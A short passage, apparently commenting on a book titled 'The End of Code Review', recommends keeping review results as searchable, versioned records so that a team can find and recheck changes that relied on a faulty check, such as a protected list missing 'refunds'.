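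*The End of Code Review* suggests keeping review results as searchable, versioned records. This would help the shop when it discovers a fault in a check. If somebody notices in March that `refunds` has been missing from the protected list since January, they can search for every pass that relied on that list to find which changes to check again.
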